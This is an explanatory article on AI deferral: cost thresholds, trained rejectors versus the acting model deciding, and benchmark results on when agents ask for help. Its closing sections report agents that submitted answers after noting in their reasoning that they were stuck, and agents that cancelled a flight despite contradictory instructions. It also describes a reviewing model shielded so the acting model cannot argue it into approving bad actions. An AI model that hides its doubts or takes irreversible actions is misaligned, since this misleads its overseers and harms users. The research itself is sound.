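# Who decides when an AI system should defer: a separately trained policy or the acting model itself

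## The deferral decision and the parts of a system that can make it

In machine learning, deferral means handing a case to a human or another system instead of acting on it. A content filter can pass a doubtful comment to a moderator, and a small language model can pass a hard question to a larger one. When an agent defers partway through a task, people usually call it escalation. The acting model is the model that produces the answer or takes the action. The expert is the person or model that receives the deferred cases and, despite the name, may be wrong. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the system and bears the consequences of its mistakes.

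Some part of the system has to pick the cases to hand over. It can be a rejector, a function separate from the acting model's answer, with someone outside setting how cautious it is. It can also be the acting model itself. Engineers have built both, and many designs in between. C. K. Chow published the basic rule for classifiers in 1970, long before language models, but agents have made the problem hard to avoid. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call an agent makes is an implicit choice not to escalate. An agent with no deferral mechanism therefore still has an unwritten deferral policy.

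### When handing over pays

Suppose that a deferral costs D, which is mostly the reviewer's time, that a wrong action costs some larger amount E, and that a correct action costs nothing. If the acting model has probability p of being right on the case in hand, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average and deferring costs D. Acting is the cheaper choice as long as (1 − p) × E is no more than D, which rearranges to

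p ≥ 1 − D/E

The right-hand side is the threshold. If an error is four times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The system should act on a case where it is 90% likely to be right, because the expected harm is 0.4 times that of deferring, but it should ask at 60%, where the expected harm is 1.6 times that of deferring. If an error is 50 times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 98%.

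DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only cutoff that minimises expected loss, provided that the estimate of p is accurate. If the estimates are too high by a fixed amount, the system applies a cutoff that is too low by the same amount. With a threshold of 75% and estimates 10 percentage points too high, it acts on cases where it is right only 65% of the time, even though the expected loss from acting on them is 1.4 times the loss from deferring. Estimates that are too low waste the reviewer's time on unnecessary deferrals.

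D is also harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or modified files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and over time they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The formula doesn't account for this effect, in which each needless deferral therefore makes the next necessary one a little less useful.

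### An expert who can also be wrong

The 75% calculation counts every deferred case as decided correctly. This holds in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments because they treat the human's recorded decision as the correct answer, but most operators cannot assume that the human is always right.

Let q be the expert's probability of being right on the same case. Deferring now costs D plus (1 − q) × E, and comparing this with the cost of acting gives a new rule: defer when

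q − p ≥ D/E

The system should defer when the expert's advantage is at least the deferral cost, measured in units of one error. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, call this Chow's rule. Their version applies to any measure of loss, and the system defers when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the deferral cost. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove the same result for a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute runs first and passes some cases to one that uses more. If the expert never errs, q is 1 and the rule reduces to the earlier threshold.

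A system should defer when the expert's accuracy advantage over the model exceeds the deferral cost. Suppose that cost is 0.10 of an error. If the model is right 80% of the time and the expert 95%, the expert's advantage is 0.15, so the system should defer. The expected loss is 0.20 if the model keeps the case and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 if it defers. If the model is right only 60% of the time and the expert 62%, the expected loss is 0.40 if the model keeps the case and 0.38 + 0.10 = 0.48 if it defers. The model should then keep the case, even though it is much less confident than in the first example.

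A rule based only on the acting model's confidence cannot get both cases right, because any cutoff that hands over the 80% case also hands over the 60% one. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence alone does as well as the optimal rule if ranking cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the expert. This happens, for instance, when the expert is equally reliable on every case. Confidence alone goes wrong when the expert is a specialist, strong on some kinds of case and worse than the acting model on the rest. It also goes wrong when some cases are close to coin flips for both the model and the expert, because the model's confidence is low on those cases and the system keeps deferring to an expert that is no more likely to be right.

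Learning to reject means training a system on the simpler problem, with a fixed penalty for abstaining and no model of who takes the case. Learning to defer adds the expert's errors to the training objective, which requires some record of how the expert performs. An operator who cannot put a number on the penalty for deferring can instead set a limit on deferrals, such as the 5% of cases that reviewers have time to read. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, every such limit corresponds to some deferral penalty, and the optimal rule has the same form either way.

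### Measuring a deferral score

Nobody observes p or q directly, so a real system uses a score as a proxy for them. Researchers judge these scores by several quantities that are easy to confuse.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system handles without deferring, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Neither means much without the other. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over the whole set, the first gives far fewer wrong answers (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives far more right ones (72% against 4.95%). We can't tell from these figures which model is better at choosing its questions. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most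 confident about, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of the cases it scores at 80% right. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case the model got right scores higher than a randomly chosen case it got wrong. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

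Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that a score can be well calibrated without ranking answers well, and vice versa. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no cutoff can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A score of 0.51 for every right answer and 0.50 for every wrong one ranks them perfectly, and a cutoff between the two values would separate them, but the 75% threshold from the cost formula would defer every question.

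An operator who tunes the cutoff on past cases with known outcomes can tolerate bad calibration if the ranking is good. If the operator instead calculates the cutoff by putting prices into the formula, the probabilities themselves must be accurate. They must also be accurate when a model weighs the costs in its own reasoning, because nobody corrects a consistent bias in its estimate before it acts.

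### Where the rejector sits

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard vocabulary for the architecture. It sorts rejectors by what passes between them and the acting model (the "predictor" in this literature) while the system runs.

A separated rejector filters inputs before they reach the acting model and uses no information from that model. An operator can attach one to any model, and the acting model does no computation on rejected inputs. But without information from the acting model, the rejector is poorly suited to predicting that model's errors. Its main use in practice is to catch inputs unlike anything in the training data.

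A dependent rejector uses the acting model's output or another of the model's properties, usually to compute a confidence score, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. It can catch both ambiguous and unusual cases, and it can be added to a finished model, but its decisions are only as reliable as the score.

An integrated rejector is a single model with an extra output that means "no answer". Training the model to answer and abstain together can improve both. However, this requires a specialized training method, and the two roles can't be told apart in the finished model.

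These labels describe the running system, not how it was trained. Hendrickx and colleagues mention a pair of networks that learn together, although the rejector then runs entirely on its own. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, also train the predictor and rejector together, but choose them from different families of functions.

By this scheme, most of what engineers now call separate deferral components are dependent. A probe is a small classifier that reads the acting model's internal activations. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, predicts with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the code will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gets 0.657. A reviewing model is a second model call that judges a proposed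 action before it runs, so it must at least see that action. Claude Code's reviewer sees the proposed action and the user's messages, but Anthropic removes the acting model's prose and tool results so that the acting model cannot argue the reviewer into a bad decision.

### Who computes the score and who sets the cutoff

Luo and colleagues write the decision in its usual form, with a scorer s and a cutoff τ, where the system answers when s(x) ≥ τ. The scorer and the cutoff are easy to separate, but arguments about whether a model should decide for itself tend to treat them as one thing.

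The simplest way to separate the score from the threshold is self-report. The acting model states a confidence along with its answer, and the operator's software compares that number with a cutoff the model does not control. Stated confidences can be coarse, however. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, tested a model trained to report its confidence and found that every value was a multiple of 0.1, so no outside cutoff could reach an operating point between 0.8 and 0.9.

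Training can also put both parts into the weights. A common recipe gives the model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + λ, so the cost formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(1 + λ), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. In practice, changing the rewards can have little effect on how often the model answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained three variants of one such method with different rewards for abstaining, the variants' coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points in 8 of 9 combinations of model and dataset.

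A model that makes the decision itself can avoid that failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test instructions should state the confidence threshold, and He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow a threshold that the user writes in the prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The user therefore controls the cutoff even though the decision happens in the model's weights, but only loosely at the top of the range, where a request for 90% accuracy produced 81%.

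Some systems have the opposite combination, in which the rejector has its own function but its cutoff is hard to change. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier and a rejector together, with a parameter in the training objective that encourages or discourages deferral. Changing that parameter means training again, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that a new rejection rate can require complete retraining when the rejector is learned jointly. Rules learned after the acting model is finished are easier to adjust. Soen and colleagues, for example, changed how often a single scorer deferred by moving only the threshold.

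| Design | What it sees | Who can change its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained rejector | The input, or features it shares with the acting model | The developer, often only by retraining |
| Post-hoc deferral rule | The input, usually with the finished model's output scores; the expert's record during training | The operator, by moving a number |
| Probe | The acting model's internal activations | Whoever runs the model and can read its activations |
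| Reviewing model | In Claude Code, user messages and proposed tool calls | The vendor writes the fixed instructions; users and administrators edit the policy |
| Self-report | Whatever is in the acting model's context | The operator, who compares the stated number with a cutoff |
| Escalation trained into the weights | Whatever is in the acting model's context | The developer, by retraining, or the user, if training has taught the model to follow a stated target |

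A model that decides for itself when to defer behaves as though it had a threshold, even if nobody set one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that this implicit threshold varies widely between models.

The reviewing model fits the last column least well. In Claude Code, users adjust a policy written in words: which infrastructure counts as trusted, which actions to block, and which exceptions to allow. According to Anthropic's documentation, an exception added by an individual developer can override an organisation's "soft" block, but no developer can override deny rules in the organisation's managed settings, which take effect before the reviewer runs. An October update in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that automated review would replace asking the user to approve each action as the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and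 Team plans.

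## The case for training a separate rejector

The main argument for a separate rejector comes from research on binary classification, where the acting model gives each input one of two labels. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue that a model can be good at choosing labels but bad at showing where those labels are wrong, so they train a separate function for each job.

### One loss for two functions

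The predictor h and the rejector r each turn an input x into a number. The sign of h(x) is the predicted label, +1 or −1. If r(x) is zero or less, the system abstains and pays a fixed price c. With true label y, the loss is

L(h, r, x, y) = 1[y·h(x) ≤ 0] × 1[r(x) > 0] + c × 1[r(x) ≤ 0]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The first term charges 1 for a wrong answer and the second charges c for an abstention. The price c plays the part of D/E in the cost formula. It has to be below 1/2, because a random guess is wrong only half the time.

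A confidence rule is a special case of this scheme. It sets r(x) = |h(x)| − γ, so the system abstains when the size of the predictor's score is at or below a cutoff γ. If the rejector can be any function from a family that includes functions of this form, the best pair of predictor and rejector is at least as good as the best confidence rule. However, the system has to learn a second function from the same limited data.

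The special case is sometimes enough. If the predictor's score were h(x) = η(x) − 1/2, where η(x) is the true probability that the label is +1, the threshold from the cost formula would become a cutoff of 1/2 − c on |h(x)|. This predictor would be the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more probable label, and no other predictor makes fewer errors.

Real predictors come from a restricted family, such as linear functions, and the best classifier in that family may assign large scores to inputs it often gets wrong. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) claims that confidence-based abstention is in general suboptimal unless the learned predictor is the Bayes classifier. The qualifier "in general" is needed because an imperfect predictor's scores can still rank cases correctly.

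### An example on a line

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri illustrate the problem with points on a line. They give no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Each input is a single number. Twenty percent of the inputs lie between −10 and −9 and have random labels, −1 or +1 with equal probability. The other 80% are spread evenly between −1 and 1, with label −1 below zero and +1 above. Each abstention incurs a loss of 0.2. The predictor must be a linear function, h(x) = x − θ, and it makes the fewest errors when θ is zero. Its confidence is then the input's distance from zero.

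If the system never abstains, it gets the 80% right and half of the 20% wrong, for a loss of 0.10. Adding a confidence cutoff makes this worse, because the inputs with the lowest confidence are the ones near zero, which the predictor always gets right. A cutoff high enough to cover the left-hand block also covers every clean input, so the system abstains on everything and loses 0.20. Moving the predictor's boundary doesn't help either. With θ at −5 and a cutoff of 5, the system abstains on the 60% of inputs between −10 and 0 and labels the rest correctly, for a loss of 0.12. The best confidence rule therefore never abstains, and loses 0.10.

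A separate rejector can be as simple as the predictor. For example, r(x) = x + 5 abstains when x < −5, which covers 20% of inputs. Each abstention adds a loss of 0.2 and the other inputs add none, so the average loss is 0.04.

The confidence rule fails because the predictor is most confident where its labels are no better than chance. The fault is in the linear score, not in the use of a cutoff. A more flexible predictor could give the left-hand block a probability of 50%, and a cutoff on its confidence would then also reach 0.04.

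Giving the predictor its own "abstain" output doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, describe points in a disc where one straight line cuts off a region of coin-flip labels and another separates the two classes in the rest. A linear predictor with a linear rejector solves this exactly, but a single model with three linear scores, one for each class and one for abstaining, cannot. The single model abstains only where the abstention score is higher than both class scores. That region is generally a wedge, but the task requires abstaining everywhere on one side of a line. As before, more complex functions would remove the difficulty.

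### Results on small datasets

*Learning with Rejection* compares a jointly trained pair with an established confidence-based method on seven small public datasets. With the price of abstaining set at 0.25, the average results were:

| Dataset | Loss, confidence rule | Loss, trained pair | Abstentions, confidence rule | Abstentions, trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6% | 2.4% |
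| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3% | 5.2% |
| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5% | 43.9% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 5.5% | 70.0% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7% | 98.0% |

The pair had the lower loss on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the liver data it abstained on almost every example, and its loss of 0.248 was barely below the 0.25 a system would get by never answering.

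These figures don't isolate the rejector's effect, because the two methods also trained different predictors. On the cod data, the pair abstained much less often and still had a lower error rate on the cases it answered (9.2% against 13.0%), so at least part of its lead came from better predictions. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri tried to make the comparison fairer by moving the confidence rule's cutoff until both methods abstained equally often, and the pair then had a lower error rate on all seven datasets. But the figure for the australian data is hard to accept. Abstaining on 17.2% of cases instead of 13.6% supposedly raised the confidence rule's error rate from 8.1% to 34.9%. A stricter cutoff only removes answers, so it could not have raised the error rate above about 8.5%.

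In *Boosting with Abstention*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri apply the same idea to boosting, which builds a classifier out of many simple rules. One of their motivating examples is a telephone system that can pass a caller to an operator when it can't reliably identify what the caller wants. They report a significant improvement over two confidence-based methods, one of which trains an ordinary boosted classifier and then searches for the best cutoff.

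### Learning where the expert is better

A fixed price for abstaining treats all deferred cases alike. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the loss that the expert would actually incur on the case, and called the result learning to defer. Their training objective adds up, over all cases,

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (expert's loss + γ)

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is an optional extra charge for deferring. If the expert's loss is the same number α on every case, the objective becomes ordinary learning to reject with a price of γ + α. Learning to reject therefore amounts to assuming an expert who is equally good at everything.

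Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma-screening model that does badly on non-pigmented melanoma. If the model learned to reject, it would pass those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them.

Records of real decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the expert with a second classifier that had extra information. In one of their datasets, COMPAS, the task is to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend. They made the simulated expert unreliable for defendants younger than average by flipping its answers 30% of the time, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system that learned to defer sent the expert more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones, and at every deferral rate it was more accurate than a system that had only learned to reject. Its best versions also beat both the model alone and the expert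 alone.

For this test, Madras and colleagues had to give the deferral function the input as well as the model's score. Their simpler design, with two cutoffs on the score, cannot treat an older and a younger defendant differently if the model gives both the same score.

### Letting the predictor specialise

The predictor doesn't need to be good at cases the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag base their case for joint training on this point in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They describe data with two groups, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly but no linear classifier can. A linear classifier trained on all the data will probably fit neither group well, because training minimizes its average error over both. The best team has a classifier that fits only the smaller group and a rejector that sends the larger one to the expert.

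A classifier that is less accurate on its own can form the better team with a human. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a drawing of 35 points adapted from Bansal and colleagues. One linear classifier gets 24 of the points right and the other gets 21. If the human never errs, the first classifier has to hand over 20 points for the team to get 34 right, but the second has to hand over only 15.

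Mozannar and Sontag tested the effect on 200 randomly generated two-group problems, using linear models. Their baseline trains a classifier on all the data, trains a second model to predict when the expert is right, and then goes with whichever is more confident. Joint training beat the baseline by 6.4 percentage points of accuracy on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1) and matched a system that knew which group each case belonged to. Both results held only when the training objective ignored the label on every case the expert got right. When those labels counted, even at half weight, joint training did no better than the baseline.

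The gains were smaller with larger models and more data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, joint training led by about 1 point on average with simulated experts, but by almost 8 points (70.1% against 62.3%) with only 2,000 training images. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language, the two methods were close to equal, at 92.9% and 92.4% with one of the simulated experts.

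An experiment on chest X-rays helps separate the value of modelling the expert from the value of specialising. Mozannar and Sontag simulated radiologists who were usually better on patients with support devices, and compared three methods: a cutoff on the classifier's own confidence, the two-model baseline, and joint training. They scored each combined system on how well it ranked X-rays that showed a condition above those that didn't. Joint training scored highest, and its lead over the cutoff was roughly twice its lead over the baseline, so about half of the improvement came from modelling the expert and about half from training everything together. When the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on all X-rays, the baseline did no better than the cutoff.

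Mozannar and Sontag's gains came from a training objective that covered the whole team. Their results don't quite support keeping the rejector apart from the predictor, though they are often read that way. The winning system on the image tasks is one network with an extra output for deferring, which Hendrickx and colleagues would call an integrated rejector, while the two-model baseline has a separate deferral component. When Mozannar and Sontag gave the deferral score its own network on CIFAR-10, the results were identical.

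### Training together or in sequence

Instead of training the predictor and rejector jointly, one can finish the predictor first and then fit a rejector to it. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that the predictor's training then cannot take into account which cases the rejector will remove. Joint training can leave those cases out of the predictor's training data, which can help if some of them are outliers that would distort the model, but it usually takes more computation.

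How much accuracy is lost by training the predictor and rejector in sequence, rather than jointly, depends on how flexible the predictor is. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, compare the best systems that the two methods could find with unlimited data. They measure flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If the predictor family has VC dimension d, some combination of data and expert makes training in sequence worse by at least 1/(d + 1). For linear classifiers with ten features, d is 11, so the worst-case loss is at least about 8 percentage points. For well-chosen families, the loss is never more than the rejector's VC dimension divided by the predictor's, so it is at most 1 point if the predictor's VC dimension is 100 times the rejector's.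 In a test on CIFAR-10, the advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier got larger.

Joint training can also stop the predictor from learning cases it could have learned, a problem that training in sequence avoids. Li and colleagues study this problem in regression, where the model predicts a number. Early on, the predictor may make large errors on some cases that it could learn with more training. The rejector responds only to the size of the error, so it rejects these cases along with those that are unpredictable by nature. The predictor then gets no more training on the learnable cases and never improves on them. Li and colleagues prove that joint training can get stuck this way. They also prove that if the family of possible predictors includes one that gives the true average outcome for every input, training on all the data and ignoring the rejector gives the best predictor,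 whichever rejector the operator adds later.

Training in sequence also did better in Mao and colleagues' experiments with deep networks, which used a fixed penalty for abstaining and had no expert to defer to. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, their two-stage method had a loss of 9.2%, against 15.0% for their own joint method and 10.4% for Mozannar and Sontag's. The two-stage method also had the lowest loss on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number photographs. These results reflect optimisation difficulties more than any inherent advantage of training in sequence, because their joint method relied on a surrogate loss (a smooth stand-in for the true loss) that is known to be hard to minimise.

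### What joint training requires

A joint method has to change the predictor's weights while it learns when to defer. Most organisations that use a large language model can't do this, either because they can access the model only through its developer's interface or because retraining it would cost too much. Mao and colleagues, who work on both approaches, call retraining a large predictor for this purpose "inconceivable" in many applications. These organisations can still fit a rejector to the model without changing its weights.

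The second requirement is a record of the expert's decisions on the same cases that the predictor learns from. Large datasets usually have one label per case, often a majority vote, and not the opinions of the person who will receive the deferrals, so a hospital that installs an X-ray system has to find out what its own radiologists are good at. Charusaie and colleagues found that training in sequence did better when there were few expert labels, because the predictor could learn from all the data and only the rejector needed the expert's decisions.

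Mozannar and Sontag dealt with the missing records by estimating them. They used real crowdworkers' labels on about 5,000 images to learn when a typical annotator errs, then filled in predicted mistakes for 50,000 more images. Their system was 96.3% accurate, against 95.1% for the two-model baseline, but it deferred 48% of the images, while the baseline deferred 21%. By the cost formula, the extra accuracy justifies the extra deferrals only if a deferral is less than about 4% as bad as an error. The objective in that experiment did not penalise deferring, so training did not discourage the system from deferring often.

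A specialised predictor also depends on its expert. In the 35-point example, the classifier that works better with the expert is less accurate alone, so an operator whose reviewers are away or overloaded should prefer the other classifier. If new reviewers have different strengths, the predictor may have been trained to leave them cases they handle poorly. There is little evidence on how often this happens, because most of these experiments simulate the expert. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, notes that nobody has thoroughly investigated the benefit of learning to reject in real collaboration with people.

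The most serious objection is that the original counterexample depends on a predictor too simple for its task. Modern networks are far more flexible than a linear predictor, and the closer a model's confidence comes to the true probability of being right, the less a separate rejector can add. This objection is largely correct for learning to reject. It is weaker for learning to defer, because even a perfect estimate of the model's own accuracy doesn't include the expert's accuracy.

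## The case for letting the acting model decide

The case for leaving the decision to the acting model rests mostly on how long tasks differ from the experiments on separate rejectors. In most of those experiments, the system answers or defers once per input, and a dataset records which answers were right. An agent on a long task faces the choice again before every tool call, and it learns more about the task as it goes.

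### Doubt that arises during the work

Often the request alone doesn't show that an agent will need help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five "blockers", pieces of information that annotators removed, obscured or contradicted. One database question, for example, mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". When Claude Opus 4.6 could explore the database, the questions it asked covered 61% of the blockers, compared with 11% when it had only the task description.

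A rejector that reads only the request would therefore miss most of these gaps. A separate component could follow the whole run, but it would have to read everything the agent has read, which costs money. It may also not be allowed to read everything. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, is not given the tool results. The acting model already has all of this in its context.

A check at the end can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) left a detail out of a task, then supplied it at a fixed point in the run. On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing detail about the goal succeeded on 40% of tasks within three attempts. Success rose to 78% when they learned it 10% of the way through the run, but only to 50% when they learned it at 30%. By 70%, the information no longer helped. The pattern was weaker on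 other benchmarks. In code repair, agents did better with a detail supplied near the end than without it (71% against 46%), which contradicts the paper's headline claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than never asking.

A rejector outputs a score, but asking for help also requires writing a question. The simulated human in HiL-Bench answers only questions that target a particular blocker, so an agent that detects a problem but can't identify its cause gets no answer.

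### The missing labels

To train a rejector, a developer needs to know what would have happened under each choice. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Last Doubt* that an agent's logs record only the results of the actions it took. The logs don't show whether a question at the fourth step would have saved a failed run, or whether the questions the agent asked in a successful run were necessary. An open-ended agent can also take actions that no dataset lists, but a language model can at least apply general knowledge to them.

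Liu and colleagues' own solution was a separate controller. They worked in a simulated environment, where they could copy the state at each decision point and try every kind of action from there: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. They trained a small controller on the resulting 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points to choose the kind of action for a larger agent. The controller raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's overall benchmark score by up to 0.0575.

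So developers can produce the missing labels in environments they can copy, such as a sandbox, but not in a customer's live bank account. The controller also relied heavily on the agent. It chose only the kind of action, and the agent wrote the question or command. The controller worked best when it handed control back to the agent after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row.

### Ways to obtain a self-judgement

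The simplest method is self-report, but stated confidences can be too coarse to be useful. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected stated confidences from eight models and calibrated them. After calibration, one model's confidence was 0.516 for every question.

A second method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to "true" as its next word. This gives a finer scale than a number written in text, but it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

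In both methods someone else sets the cutoff, while the other two leave the whole decision to the model. In the first of these, a developer tells the model that it may answer "I don't know", or gives it a tool for contacting a human, and hopes that it uses the option well. In the second, the developer trains the model to ask, rewarding useful questions and penalizing needless ones.

### Bayesian self-escalation

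In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out the mathematics of deferring partway through an answer. A small "junior" model works for up to T steps and can hand over to a larger "senior" model at any step.

The decision depends on the competence posterior, B_t, which is the probability, given the evidence up to step t, that the junior's finished answer would be right. The evidence at each step is a number such as the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. A developer first runs the junior on problems with known answers and estimates how often each value of this signal occurs in successful and in failed runs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies is λ, and each new signal e adds its λ to the running total:

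log-odds of success at step t = starting log-odds + λ(e₁) + … + λ(e_t)

If the junior solves 60% of problems, the starting odds of success are 3 to 2. A signal that is twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones halves the odds to 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. A second such signal halves them again to 3 to 8, or 27%.

The comparison of costs adds one item to the earlier rule for a fallible expert: finishing alone also costs κ for each remaining step. With γ as the cost of handing over, L as the cost of a wrong answer and q as the senior's probability of being right, escalating is cheaper when

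B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

The last term is the computation that the junior saves by stopping.

This comparison leaves out a third choice, taking one more step before deciding. Another step may settle the doubt with a much smaller penalty than a handover. Shaikh therefore finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where the junior compares answering with escalating. One step earlier, it compares escalating now with taking one more step and then making the best available choice, and so on back to the start. Shaikh proves that the best policy is always a cutoff on B_t, but the cutoff can change from step to step.

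The difference between the simple comparison and the best policy can be large. In a 40-step simulation, the penalties were 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each step, and the senior was right 90% of the time. The simple comparison gave a first cutoff of 0.828. Because the junior's starting probability was 0.60, this rule escalated 62% of problems at the first token. The best policy kept its cutoff between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it rose to 0.75. It escalated 40% of problems, compared with 68% under the simple comparison, and raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%.

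In practice B_t is only an estimate, and Shaikh bounds the regret, which is the extra cost of acting on the estimate instead of the true probability. A mistaken estimate changes the decision only if it falls on the other side of the cutoff from the truth. The truth is then closer to the cutoff than to the estimate, and near the cutoff the two actions cost almost the same. It follows that

regret ≤ L × average distance between the estimated and true B_t

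If the estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average, the extra loss per problem is at most 5% of the loss from one wrong answer. This bound applies to a single choice between escalating and finishing, made at the cutoff from the simple comparison, so it doesn't directly cover the best step-by-step policy.

The update also assumes that a run's signals are independent of each other once we know whether the run will succeed. Shaikh acknowledges that this is false for real text. Neighbouring tokens carry overlapping evidence, so adding up their λ values counts some of it more than once and makes the estimate too extreme. In a simulation with correlated signals, the method still had a slightly lower total cost than a rule that reacted to single tokens (0.158 against 0.166). Confident mistakes did more damage. When 30% of failing runs gave the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell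 from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior escalated less often.

Shaikh tested a simpler version on 257 Python problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter junior model and a 7-billion-parameter senior model. A logistic regression estimated B_t from running averages of three signals. The cutoff stayed constant, so the changing cutoff remains untested on real models. The pair solved 74.7% of the problems, compared with 62.3% for the junior alone and 80.9% for the senior. A rule that let the junior finish before deciding whether to defer needed 43% more tokens to reach about 75%. That comparison counts junior and senior tokens equally.

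Despite its name, "self-escalation" uses a trained estimator, rather than the junior itself, to judge the junior's work from its signals. Someone has to label the runs that the estimator learns from, and the operator's costs determine the cutoffs. In Hendrickx and colleagues' vocabulary, this is a dependent rejector that runs during generation. Shaikh advises against training a model to make the whole decision, because a change in prices would require retraining it. His results support deciding partway through, but they don't show that the acting model should decide.

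### Do agents ask when they should?

HiL-Bench compares how often models pass a task when they have all the information with how often they pass when they must ask for it. These are the results on the database tasks, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts:

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Blockers it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
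|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, no model passed more than about one in ten when it had to ask. These pass rates understate how well the models ask, because missing a single blocker fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each blocker would find all 3.8 (the average number) in only about 15% of attempts. The share of blockers each model asked about is a fairer measure, but it is also low.

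The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason to stop, such as a failed tool or conflicting records. A model scores only if it completes the task without the problem and declines or asks about the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. Some agents cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that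 the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

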